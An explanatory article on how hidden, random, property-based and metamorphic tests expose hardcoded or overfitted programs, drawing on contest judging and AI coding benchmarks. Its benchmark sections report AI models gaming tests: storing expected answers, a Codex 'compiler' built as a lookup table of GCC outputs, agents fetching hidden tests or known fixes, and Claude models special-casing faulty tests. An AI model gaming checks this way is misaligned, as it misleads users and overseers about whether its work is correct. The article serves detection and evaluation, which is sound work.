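# Hidden, randomized, property-based and metamorphic tests as checks against hardcoded solutions

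## Hardcoded solutions and what a test can see of them

Programmers check software mostly with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A collection of tests is a test suite. Programming contests and university courses grade code with test suites, and developers of language models use them to decide which of a model's attempts at a program to reward in training. A program can pass a suite without solving the task, either by storing the expected outputs for the known test inputs, which programmers call hardcoding, or by following a rule that happens to fit those inputs and few others. Hidden tests, randomly generated inputs, property-based tests and metamorphic tests are ways to expose such programs.

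### How a program gets its grade

A coding task describes the valid inputs and the output wanted for each. A person or a model submits a program, and a script runs it on the test inputs. The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It may be a stored answer, a trusted second program (a reference solution), a checker that judges an output when several are valid, or a general statement about correct outputs. Usually a program passes only if it gets every test right.

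*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for cheating in programming tasks, puts four files in one directory: the problem statement, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them. The model can open all four, so the test cases are visible tests, meaning the solver can read or run them while working. The researchers also withhold some cases from the model, and those are hidden tests.

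In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace this use of the word "oracle" to William Howden in 1978. They point out that decades of work on generating test inputs automatically did not solve the problem of telling whether the outputs are right. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check each output by hand, which is one reason for a grader to make do with a short list of inputs and stored answers.

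Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a grader to train a language model. The model produces attempts, a program automatically decides which to reward, and an update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, using the method for mathematics and instruction following. Its reward function takes a prompt and an answer and returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct, otherwise 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also applied the idea to contest programming, checking programs against predefined test cases. The code for this can be very short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a teaching version that saves the submitted program alongside its tests, runs them for at most three seconds, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if not. A variant in *ExecVerify* (2026) sets the reward to the share of tests passed,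 so a program that stored the answers to two of three tests would earn two thirds of the full reward.

For each question, the DeepSeek model produced 16 attempts, and the training algorithm turned each reward into an "advantage": the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the separate reward that DeepSeek gave for correct formatting. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. If two of the four passing programs are lists of stored answers, they get the same advantage as the two real solutions.

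Developers had reasons to trust tests more than a second neural network that scores the answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks, including test cases, "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural scorers for reasoning tasks because they had proved open to reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. When the code is run, a program that merely looks right earns nothing, but one that gives right outputs on the tests and wrong outputs elsewhere still earns the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that graders that run only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

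### Why known answers cannot settle the matter

Hardcoded solutions are older than language models. F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) describes them as malicious compliance by a human programmer who is asked to write a function that adds two numbers. In an example from Princeton University slides, the tests check 1+2, 2+2, 3+5 and 27+15, and the submitted function is a list of pairs with their sums, plus a last line that returns 4 for everything else. The list has no entry for 2+2, which the last line covers.

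However long a finite list of tests is, a wrong program can pass it if the list omits any valid input. Changing a correct program's output to a wrong value on one omitted input makes the program incorrect, but its outputs on every test stay the same. Someone who reads the source code may notice the change, but a grader who only compares outputs on the tests cannot.

Taken alone, this argument would discredit every finite test suite, including suites that work well in practice, because it ignores how the program was written. A programmer who doesn't know which inputs the grader will use can match the expected outputs with a stored list only by luck, so agreement on even a few well-chosen inputs is decent evidence of a general solution. If the programmer knows the inputs and answers, matching them takes no luck, and agreement is much weaker evidence.

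### One task, one solution, four wrong programs

A small task makes the differences easy to follow. Given a non-empty list of integers, return the largest sum of any non-empty contiguous run, that is, of any stretch of neighboring elements. Call it the largest-run task, and give it three visible tests:

- [2, 3] gives 5
- [4, -6, 1] gives 4
- [1, 2, -5, 4] gives 4

There are 137,560 lists of one to four integers from −9 to 9. The three tests check the output for three of them, leaving the other 137,557 untested.

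A correct solution needs one pass through the list. At each element, it finds the best run that ends there, which is either the element alone or the element added to the best run ending just before it.

```python
def correct(xs):
    best = cur = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

The table program stores the visible answers and returns 0 for any other list. The table-with-fallback program stores the same answers but, for any other list, returns its largest element.

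```python
ANSWERS = {(2, 3): 5, (4, -6, 1): 4, (1, 2, -5, 4): 4}

def table(xs):
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(xs), 0)

def table_with_fallback(xs):
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(xs), max(xs))
```

The positives-only program has no stored answers. It finds the largest sum of consecutive positive numbers, or returns the largest element if none is positive.

```python
def positives_only(xs):
    if max(xs) <= 0:
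        return max(xs)
    best = cur = 0
    for x in xs:
        cur = cur + x if x > 0 else 0
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

The last wrong program is nearly correct, but both running totals start at 0 and never drop below it, so it returns 0 when every element is negative (the all-negative bug). It would be correct if the task also allowed the empty run, whose sum is 0.

```python
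def all_negative_bug(xs):
    best = cur = 0
    for x in xs:
        cur = max(0, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best
```

All five programs pass the three visible tests. Three further inputs pull them apart (wrong outputs in bold):

| Program | [2, 3] | [4, -6, 1] | [1, 2, -5, 4] | [1, 1] | [3, -1, 3] | [-2, -7] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | -2 |
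| Table | 5 | 4 | 4 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Table with fallback | 5 | 4 | 4 | **1** | **3** | -2 |
| Positives only | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **3** | -2 |
| All-negative bug | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | **0** |

The programs range from stored answers to an honest mistake. The table program computes nothing. The table-with-fallback program is similar but less blatant than it looks, because its fallback, the largest element, is already the right answer to two of the visible tests. It would still pass without two of its three stored entries. The positives-only program follows a real rule, but the rule works only when no worthwhile run crosses a zero or a negative number, as is the case in the visible tests. The all-negative bug is the kind of mistake a competent programmer makes.

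Gabor and colleagues sort submissions in much the same way, into hardcoded test cases, heuristic solutions that lack generality, and legitimate but incorrect attempts. They hesitate over the heuristic solutions, which might be a solver's best effort at a problem too hard to finish. The positives-only program raises the same doubt, because its code doesn't show whether its author exploited the tests or misread the task. This doubt matters less to someone who only needs to know whether a score can be trusted. In a 2025 page on models that cheat in evaluations, the US standards agency NIST takes the view that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement, regardless of the model's.

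Trained models do write table programs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) prints one by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to write a function that turns a list of numbers into a single number, and it could see two tests. Its code returned the expected answers for those tests, 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], and returned 0 for anything else. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of which about 1.2% contained cheating, then trained it by RLVR on arithmetic puzzles with loopholes. The example therefore shows that such training can produce hardcoding, but not how often ordinary models do it. Gabor and colleagues also found two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, hardcoding test cases in a setting built to make it easy.

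The same training also produced honest mistakes. In a task whose rearranged list had to start with 1, Qwen3-8B wrote a general routine that sorted the numbers and limited how far each could rise above the one before it, but never set the first number to 1. Every visible test list already contained a 1, so the omission caused no failures there, just as the all-negative bug causes none when no test uses an all-negative list.

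Something similar happens outside programming. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a logical rule that explains why some trains travel east and others west. Several models trained by RLVR sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead. To test whether the grader caused this, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, changing only how the grader checked the rule. Listing became more common when the grader checked only the known trains, but stayed near zero when it renamed the trains before checking.

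### False acceptance and false rejection

A test suite can err by passing a wrong program (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false rejection). Many papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but which is which depends on what the author is looking for. Helff and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the grader accepts, while Gabor and colleagues, who are trying to detect cheating, use it for a legitimate solution that their detector flags.

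Trying to reduce one error can increase the other. Suppose someone tries to strengthen the largest-run suite by adding a fourth test that expects 0 for the empty list. The task statement rules out empty lists, so the test is invalid. The correct program crashes on it, and so do the table-with-fallback and positives-only programs. The table program and the program with the all-negative bug return 0 and pass. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the count of programs under the three visible tests, and the second is the count with the fourth test added.

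| | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** (1 in all) | right verdict: 1 → 0 | false rejection: 0 → 1 |
| **Wrong program** (4 in all) | false acceptance: 4 → 2 | right verdict: 0 → 2 |

The new test halves the false acceptances but rejects the only correct program. If the fourth test is instead a valid one, [3, -1, 3] gives 5, false acceptances fall from four to one and the correct program still passes. The trade-off therefore comes from faulty or overly narrow tests, not from strictness itself. Faulty tests are common enough to matter. Among the 154 contest problems in their benchmark, Gabor and colleagues identified nine where the grader accepts only one of several valid outputs or where some tests break the problem's own rules. They saw far more cheating on those nine, some of which a solver could hardly pass without hardcoding or altering the tests.

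Barr and colleagues describe the two errors formally by comparing an oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. In general, no oracle can be both. But soundness here concerns only the behavior that the grader observes, so it may guarantee little about the rest of the program. In the largest-run suite, the three stored answers are correct, and any program that gets one of those outputs wrong is rejected. The four false acceptances come from judging the whole program by three correct outputs.

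### Four remedies

Each remedy checks the program against more than the visible pairs. Hidden tests are input-output pairs that the solver never sees, such as [3, -1, 3] gives 5, so it can't copy the answers. Random testing draws new inputs from a generator and needs an oracle that can judge the output for any of them. For the largest-run task, the oracle can be a slow reference solution that adds up every possible run. A property is a statement that must hold for a correct program's output on every valid input. For instance, the largest run can never be smaller than the sum of the whole list, but the table program breaks this rule by returning 0 for [1, 1]. A metamorphic relation links the outputs on two or more related inputs, and a grader can check it without knowing the right answer to any of them. For example, reversing a list leaves its largest run unchanged, but the table program returns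 5 for [2, 3] and 0 for [3, 2].

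## Keeping tests hidden from the solver

Hidden tests need less new tooling than the other remedies because the evaluator can take them from an ordinary test suite. The evaluator splits the suite into visible and hidden tests, keeps the hidden ones out of the solver's workspace, runs them after the solver finishes, and compares the pass rates of the two sets.

### The procedure

The task description has to contain every requirement that a hidden test checks. Otherwise a solver can fail by guessing wrong about an unstated requirement. Running a reference solution on both the visible and hidden tests catches many faulty tests, including the empty-list test in the largest-run task. Showing the solver a few tests is optional, but it clarifies details that descriptions tend to leave vague, such as the output format, and gives the evaluator a pass rate to compare with the hidden one.

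Tests and known fixes are harder to hide when the solver is a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, edit files and often search the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* studied SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that developers have since fixed in public code. The fixes are therefore on the web and sometimes in the project's version history. A second model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In other cases, one agent found a web page with the hidden tests and the official fix, and another got hold of the hidden test files and hardcoded the error message they expected.

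Jain then closed these routes with a stricter setup that deletes the version history before the agent starts, restores it only for scoring, and blocks network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt.

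The hidden tests should run only after the solver has stopped. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes agents that could use an oracle while they worked but could not read its source code. They reached nearly perfect scores by writing the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, leaving the library they had to build unused or missing. Hiding the test code does little if the solver can keep adjusting to the score. For the same reason, a hidden suite becomes less effective when an evaluator reuses it across many attempts.

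The last step is to calculate the gap by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate. A report should give both rates, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

### Splitting at random or by kind

The simplest way to split a suite into visible and hidden tests is to shuffle it. Suppose the author of the largest-run tests wrote three more: [7] gives 7, [5, -9, 2, 2] gives 5, and [1, 1, 1] gives 3. There are 20 ways to show three of the six tests and hide the rest. A table program that stores the answers to the visible tests fails all the hidden ones in every split. The table-with-fallback program passes in the 4 splits where [2, 3] and [1, 1, 1] are both visible, because the largest element is the right answer to the other four tests. The positives-only program and the program with the all-negative bug pass all six tests, however they are split.

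Randomly splitting the tests would not catch those two. The test author never thought of a run that crosses a negative number, or of an all-negative list, so the hidden half doesn't include those cases either. But a large gap in pass rate between the two halves is good evidence that the solver fitted the program to the visible tests. If a program doesn't depend on which tests were visible, its expected pass rate is the same on both halves, however bad the program is.

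In a split by kind, the solver sees tests of single features, and tests that combine features stay hidden. In the largest-run task, the visible test [2, 3] checks that the program adds neighbors, [4, -6, 1] checks that it stops at a negative number that would lower the total, and [-2, -7] checks that it handles an all-negative list. A hidden test such as [3, -1, 3] requires the program both to add neighbors and to decide whether to include a negative number.

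An evaluator can also hide fresh tests of the same kind as the visible ones. In the table below, the fresh tests are [6, 1], [5, -8, 2] and [-3, -4], with answers 7, 5 and −3. The hidden combinations are [3, -1, 3], [-4, 2, -1, 5] and [-5, 2, 2, -1, 4, -9], with answers 5, 6 and 7. The two table programs store the answers to the three visible tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden, same kind | Hidden, combinations |
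|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Table | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Table with fallback | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Positives only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All-negative bug | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The tests that combine features catch the positives-only program, which passes every test of a single feature. But its gap on these tests is 100 points, the same as for the two table programs, and only new tests of the same kind as the visible ones distinguish it from them. The program with the all-negative bug has a negative gap because the test it fails is visible, so an honest author could notice the failure and fix it.

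### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) splits the tests for 30 large programming tasks by kind. The visible tests exercise single features, and the hidden ones combine features as a real user would. Each task comes with a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. Each also has a reference program that passes both suites, ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

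The researchers made about two thousand runs with three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several models. An outer search loop repeatedly prompted the agent for revisions. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their pass rates on hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of the three search loops. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps, and longer searches did not reliably shrink them.

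The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of the reference program. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length according to the abstract, or 27 according to the body of the paper. This figure describes the bad runs better than the typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

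Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The explanation is plausible, but length predicts the gap poorly, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The researchers note that some small tasks involve difficult interactions, while some large ones divide into separate parts.

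### A stored compiler and a database in pieces

One of the largest gaps came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its own "compiler" computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source text, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. This larger version of the table program passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

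Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search loop, AIDE, selected the hash table instead because it ranked versions by visible score. Ranking them by hidden score would have selected the compiler, but the hidden tests would then have guided the work and stopped being an independent check on it.

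On the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for each command in SQL, a language for querying databases. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap that did not come from stored answers. It failed on a query that used JOIN to link rows for employees and departments, GROUP BY to gather rows that shared a value in a column from the join, and HAVING to filter the groups. Each command worked alone, but the program kept no shared record of tables and columns, so the grouping code could not find columns that the join had brought in.

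### Making the combination tests visible

If agents fail on combinations only because they were never shown any, adding combination tests to the visible suite should close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages, first adding some combination tests and then adding ones about as hard as those in the hidden suite, which they left unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when they added combinations. (The 65-point gap described above was for a single example database.) The task has only 11 hidden tests, so one failed test is worth 9 points.

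On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, while on several others it barely moved. The researchers' explanation is that extra tests help an agent that could already build the combined feature but had no reason to, and can backfire when the combination is hard, because the agent then has to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. The gap alone can't confirm this, because it grows whether the agent passes more of the visible tests or fewer of the hidden ones, which are very different outcomes.

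### A compiler from outside the benchmark

An appendix applies SpecBench's C tests to Claude's C Compiler, which was not developed on SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, with the GCC torture suite as its target. The compiler passes all of that suite's more than 900 C programs, which developers use to check production compilers. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

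Nearly all the failures involved invalid code. Of the hidden tests, 61 contain mistakes that the compiler should reject, such as a call with too many arguments or a variable defined twice. Claude's C Compiler accepted many of these. This weakness came from a gap in the torture suite, which checks that valid programs give the right output but doesn't check that invalid ones produce an error.

The 14.5-point figure is hard to interpret because tests hidden in one evaluation can be familiar to a program's developers from elsewhere. The compiler's developers had not used SpecBench's visible tests, but they had used the torture suite, which supplies 150 of the 299 hidden tests. If the compiler passes all 150, as its full marks on that suite suggest, it passes only about 66% of the other 149, and the gap on those is about 31 points.

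### Whether every gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking and write that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", because the hidden tests add no new requirements and a program that meets the specification passes both the visible and the hidden tests. This is true of finished programs, but an unfinished program will usually pass more easy tests than hard ones even if the agent gamed nothing, and a test of one feature is usually easier than a test of three. Codex's genuine C compiler has a gap of 10 points, which is mild reward hacking by the paper's definition, even though the paper presents this compiler as the real attempt that the search did not select.

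The researchers' own inspection of the programs also counts against their definition. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were far more common, and they say the divided SQL database was not deliberate hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap mostly reflected skill. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar problem in training experiments that measured hacking as the difference between the rewards from a weak and a strong checker. Honest but buggy attempts that passed the weak checker also added to the difference.

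The same doubt applies to the labels in an earlier study by the same team, included in SpecBench's appendix. On 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, agents sped up small routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The researchers labeled an attempt as hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one, which was true of 73.8% of attempts. Some of these were real exploits, but the label also covers a routine that is truly faster but takes up too little of the training time to matter. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, where the visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set, the share was 46.8%. The two sets of tasks differ too much to attribute the gap in these shares to how the visible and hidden scores were split.

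Zhao and colleagues also interpret the gap more modestly, as showing how far the visible tests can overstate a program's quality. The objections above don't undermine that interpretation, and it is enough for someone deciding whether to use the SQL database. Finding out whether an agent stored answers also requires hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones. The hash-table compiler would fail on new C programs that each test one feature, while the SQL database would probably handle new queries that each use one command. SpecBench compares only two groups of tests, so its gap can't distinguish these two cases.

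### Hidden tests in system cards

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses hidden tests that are much closer to the visible ones. Its system cards, the testing and safety reports that accompany new models, include results on coding problems where earlier models were prone to hardcode answers or add special cases for the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the hidden tests as "fuzzed versions" of the visible ones, meaning altered copies. The "hack rate" is the percentage of problems on which the model's solution fails the hidden tests. A separate automatic classifier also checks the model's output for hacking.

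Anthropic reported the first results for Claude 4 in May 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) added Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and the card for Sonnet 4.5 followed in September with a revised set of problems.

| Model | Classifier, original set | Hidden tests, original set | Classifier, revised set | Hidden tests, revised set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 64% | 41% |
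| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 16% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 1% | 1% |

On the original set, Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests three times as often as the classifier flagged it. Ordinary bugs are a likely reason, since a program with a bug like the all-negative one counts as a hack if a hidden test exposes it, though the classifier may also have missed some hardcoding. For Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, the classifier's rate was nearly twice the hidden-test rate, which suggests that many solutions contained special cases and still passed the hidden tests.

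Transcripts that Anthropic published from a separate evaluation show how that can happen. The task was to write a function that computes integrals, and one of the four visible tests had a deliberately wrong answer. Sonnet 3.7 first wrote a correct routine, then added stored answers for all four tests. The published code returns 0.3333 for x² without checking the range, so a hidden test that asked for the integral of x² from 0 to 2, which is about 2.67, would expose it. Opus 4 added a special case for the faulty test alone, which applies only to the range from 0 to 1. Every other input still goes to the correct routine, so a hidden test with a different function or range would not reveal the special case, though a reader of the code would see it at once. Gabor and colleagues compared several ways of detecting cheating and found that hidden tests added very little when a language model was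 already judging the solutions.

The figures also depend heavily on the choice of problems. From the original problem set to the revised one, Opus 4's hidden-test rate fell from 13% to 6% and its classifier rate rose from 9% to 16%, although the model had not changed. Anthropic had fixed bugs that slightly inflated the hidden-test rates and had added problems on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had shown hacking. In the revised set, the hidden tests cover only some of the problems that the classifier scores, so the two rates can't be compared problem for problem.

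The selection also favors Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic chose problems on which earlier models had failed. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 41% for Sonnet 3.7 to 1% for Sonnet 4.5, but it makes the true size of the improvement uncertain. Anthropic advises readers to compare models rather than rely on the absolute figures, and says the evaluations do not reflect hacking rates in real use.

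No honest program can pass an impossible task, so cheating on one can't be confused with an honest bug. On Anthropic's set of such tasks, Sonnet 4.5 hacked 53% of the time without special instructions and 20% of the time when instructed not to hardcode and to report faulty tests. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, gives rates of 37.5% and 20.0% on impossible coding problems for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't pass honestly, which may differ from how often it cheats on a problem it could solve.

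## Secret test data and precomputed answers in programming contests

Programming contests relied on hidden tests long before anyone graded language models. The judges don't know the contestants, who have a reason to look for shortcuts. The best-known contest is the ICPC (International Collegiate Programming Contest), in which university teams of three share one computer for five hours. The IOI (International Olympiad in Informatics) is for school students, and the website Codeforces holds frequent contests open to anyone.

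### What a verdict gives away

According to *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), which dates back to 1988, ICPC judges prepare two sets of data for each problem. They publish one as a sample in the problem statement and keep the other secret. A team learns only that its program passed, or that it failed because of a compilation error, a crash, too much time or a wrong answer. Each rejection except a compilation error adds 20 penalty minutes if the team later solves the problem. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) add that the system starts the program afresh for every test case, so the program can't keep anything in memory between tests.

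Contests differ in how much they tell teams about a failed submission. Under NERC's *Contest Rules*, which govern the ICPC's Northern Eurasia contest, a team learns the verdict and the number of the failed test. The sample tests come first, so a team that fails test 1 knows which input broke its program. Under the ICPC's *Contest Rules* for another regional contest, teams learn only the name of the verdict.

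Even a verdict with no further detail reveals a little about the secret test data. A contestant could submit a program that crashes if the first number in the input is above 1,000, loops forever if it is negative, and prints a wrong answer otherwise. The verdict then shows which condition the first test met, which gives the contestant at most about 1.6 bits of information. The *Competition Rules* (2022) of the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI) allow 50 submissions per task. Fifty three-way verdicts carry at most 79 bits, enough to encode two 32-bit integers but not a long list.

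A more ordinary risk is that a program passes by guessing. Verhoeff and colleagues warn that this can happen when the only possible outputs are yes and no, and they ask for enough separate test files to prevent it. A program that guesses at random passes ten separate yes/no tests about once in a thousand tries.

### Generator, validator and checker

Judges write programs called generators to produce inputs too large to type by hand, such as a list of 100,000 numbers. Codeforces developed a library for writing them, called testlib. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write testlib generators for thousands of contest problems. Each generator reads conditions such as input size from its command line and prints one input, and a reference solution computes the expected answer. The random seed comes from a hash of the command, so the same command produces the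 same test on any machine. Adding a meaningless label to the command changes the seed and produces a new test. An evaluator can store a large test suite as a short list of commands.

A generator can easily produce inputs that break the problem's rules. For example, if a problem requires a network of one-way links without loops, randomly chosen links will often form a loop. A separate program, the validator, checks that each input obeys every rule in the statement. Human judges need a validator too; Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the validator to prevent false rejections and a varied generator to reduce false acceptances.

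The checker judges the output. ICPC systems come with a standard one that compares the program's output with the stored answer word by word, and can allow a small tolerance for decimals. That is enough for the largest-run task, which has one right answer per list. If the task also asked where the best run starts and ends, the list [3, -3, 3] would have three right answers: the first element, the last element and the whole list. A custom checker accepts all three by adding up the run that the program reports. For that version of the task, the three programs could look like this:

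```python
import random

def generate(n, low, high, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    return [rng.randint(low, high) for _ in range(n)]

def valid(xs):
    return 1 <= len(xs) <= 100_000 and all(
        type(x) is int and abs(x) <= 10**9 for x in xs)

def check(xs, start, end, best):   # best: from the reference solution
    return 0 <= start <= end < len(xs) and sum(xs[start:end + 1]) == best
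```

The validator would have rejected the faulty empty-list test, but validators have bugs too. Zhou and colleagues ask a language model for 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then keep whichever of three candidate validators classifies the most inputs correctly. Wang and colleagues run their validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement. This catches a validator that is too strict but not one that omits a rule, and they have no automatic way to fix the omission.

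The reference solution needs checking too. Verhoeff and colleagues want several for each problem, written independently and in at least two families of programming languages. The problem's author withholds the intended method at first so that the other judges don't copy a mistake in it. The judges also write programs that ought to fail, usually because they are too slow. They set the time limit between the slowest program they want to accept and the fastest they want to reject. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* has a folder for both correct and incorrect judge solutions. The four wrong programs for the largest-run task would belong there, since a test suite that passes any of them is incomplete.

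### Hacks

Codeforces also lets contestants attack each other's programs. During a round, the site judges submissions on a small set of secret tests called pretests, and it runs the full set only after the round ends. Under the default rules, which the site's founder posted as MikeMirzayanov in about 2012, a contestant whose program has passed the pretests can lock the problem. Locking gives up the right to resubmit but lets the contestant read the programs of the roughly 40 people in the same room. A contestant who spots a mistake can hack the program by submitting an input that should expose the mistake, or a generator that prints one. A validator checks the input, and the site runs the program on it. If the program fails, the hacker gains 100 points and the program's author loses the points for that problem. The hacker loses 50 points for a failed hack.

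*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates hacking with a language model and reduces a successful hack to three conditions: the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the target program doesn't. A hacker who can read the code needs far fewer guesses than a random generator. For example, anyone who reads the positives-only program closely can write [3, -1, 3] at once. Codeforces forbids contestants from disguising their code, which keeps it readable.

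According to Codeforces' original announcement of hacks, contestants never see the input that broke their program. If they did, they could add a stored answer for that input instead of fixing the program. They may fix the program and resubmit it if the problem isn't locked, but the new version has to pass both the pretests and the hack.

How Codeforces uses a hack's input afterwards depends on the type of round. When it introduced Educational Rounds in 2015, it opened all complete solutions to hacking for 24 hours after the contest, added every successful hack to the official tests and judged everyone again. According to the announcement, the judges' own tests would probably be incomplete. The hacking period is now 12 hours, according to awoo's (2026) announcement of Educational Round 188. MikeMirzayanov later gave stronger contestants a week after almost any contest to hack its solutions,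 which he calls uphacking. Successful inputs automatically join the problem's tests, but programs that passed during the contest keep their verdicts. He bans hacks of deliberately wrong programs because people could use them to fill the suite with pointless tests.

Hacks depend on a correct validator and a correct reference solution. In a comment under awoo's announcement, a participant linked to a hack whose input seemed to break the problem's rules but had passed the validator. In an earlier round, according to a comment on I_am_Polish_Girl's blog, the organizers had to delete tests containing an illegal zero, cancel the hacks that used it and judge every submission again. A hack also cannot reveal an error in the reference solution if that solution is the only source of the expected output.

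*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects successful hacks from Codeforces into a dataset for testing machine-written code. Hort and Moonen value these inputs because they are edge cases that take a lot of work to write by hand, and each one broke a program someone had thought was correct.

### Weak data in real contests

In late 2025, the contestant namespace_std submitted a program and immediately noticed that it stored large numbers in a 32-bit type instead of a 64-bit one. The program passed the full set of tests anyway. Nobody could use a hack to add a test that caught the bug, because the organizers had disabled hacking for the easier problems both during and after the round. djm03178 complained about the same policy, guessing that some people dislike seeing accepted programs fail later or find it unfair to earn points by hacking easy problems. The practice was still in use in spring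 2026, when *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)* (wakanda-forever and wuhudsm, 2026) announced that five of the seven problems would be closed to hacks.

Judging time also limits the number of tests. Each one runs on thousands of programs, so organizers don't always keep every hack. In *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong*, ShirayukiNoa (2025) reported that a successful hack seemed to be missing from the final tests, and that a program it would have broken passed them. If a problem allows many cases in one file, organizers can combine the hacks, and djm03178 points to a contest where they did.

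ICPC test data has gaps as well. *A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025*, by a proctor at that regional contest, describes a program that passed even though its running time grows with the fourth power of n, and n could be 300. The proctor was slightly surprised, since 300⁴ is 8.1 billion. The program may have been fast enough to deserve its pass, or the tests may have lacked an input that made it slow. Writing slow solutions in advance and confirming that they fail is meant to catch such missing inputs.

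### Tables that are correct

Stronger secret data would have caught namespace_std's bug, but it can't catch a program that is right for every valid input, even if the program only prints stored answers. Suppose the only input is an integer from 1 to 50. A contestant can compute all fifty answers with a program far too slow for the time limit, then paste them into the source code of the submission. Every hidden test has to use one of those fifty inputs, so the submission will pass.

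Rejecting this program would be a mistake, because it handles every valid input and so isn't hardcoding. The table program for the largest-run task looks similar, but stores answers for only three of the many valid lists. A reviewer who sees a long list of constants therefore has to compare it with the range of valid inputs before calling it cheating. With only fifty inputs, the evaluator can also test them all. A pass then shows that the program handles every valid input, provided it always gives the same output for the same input.

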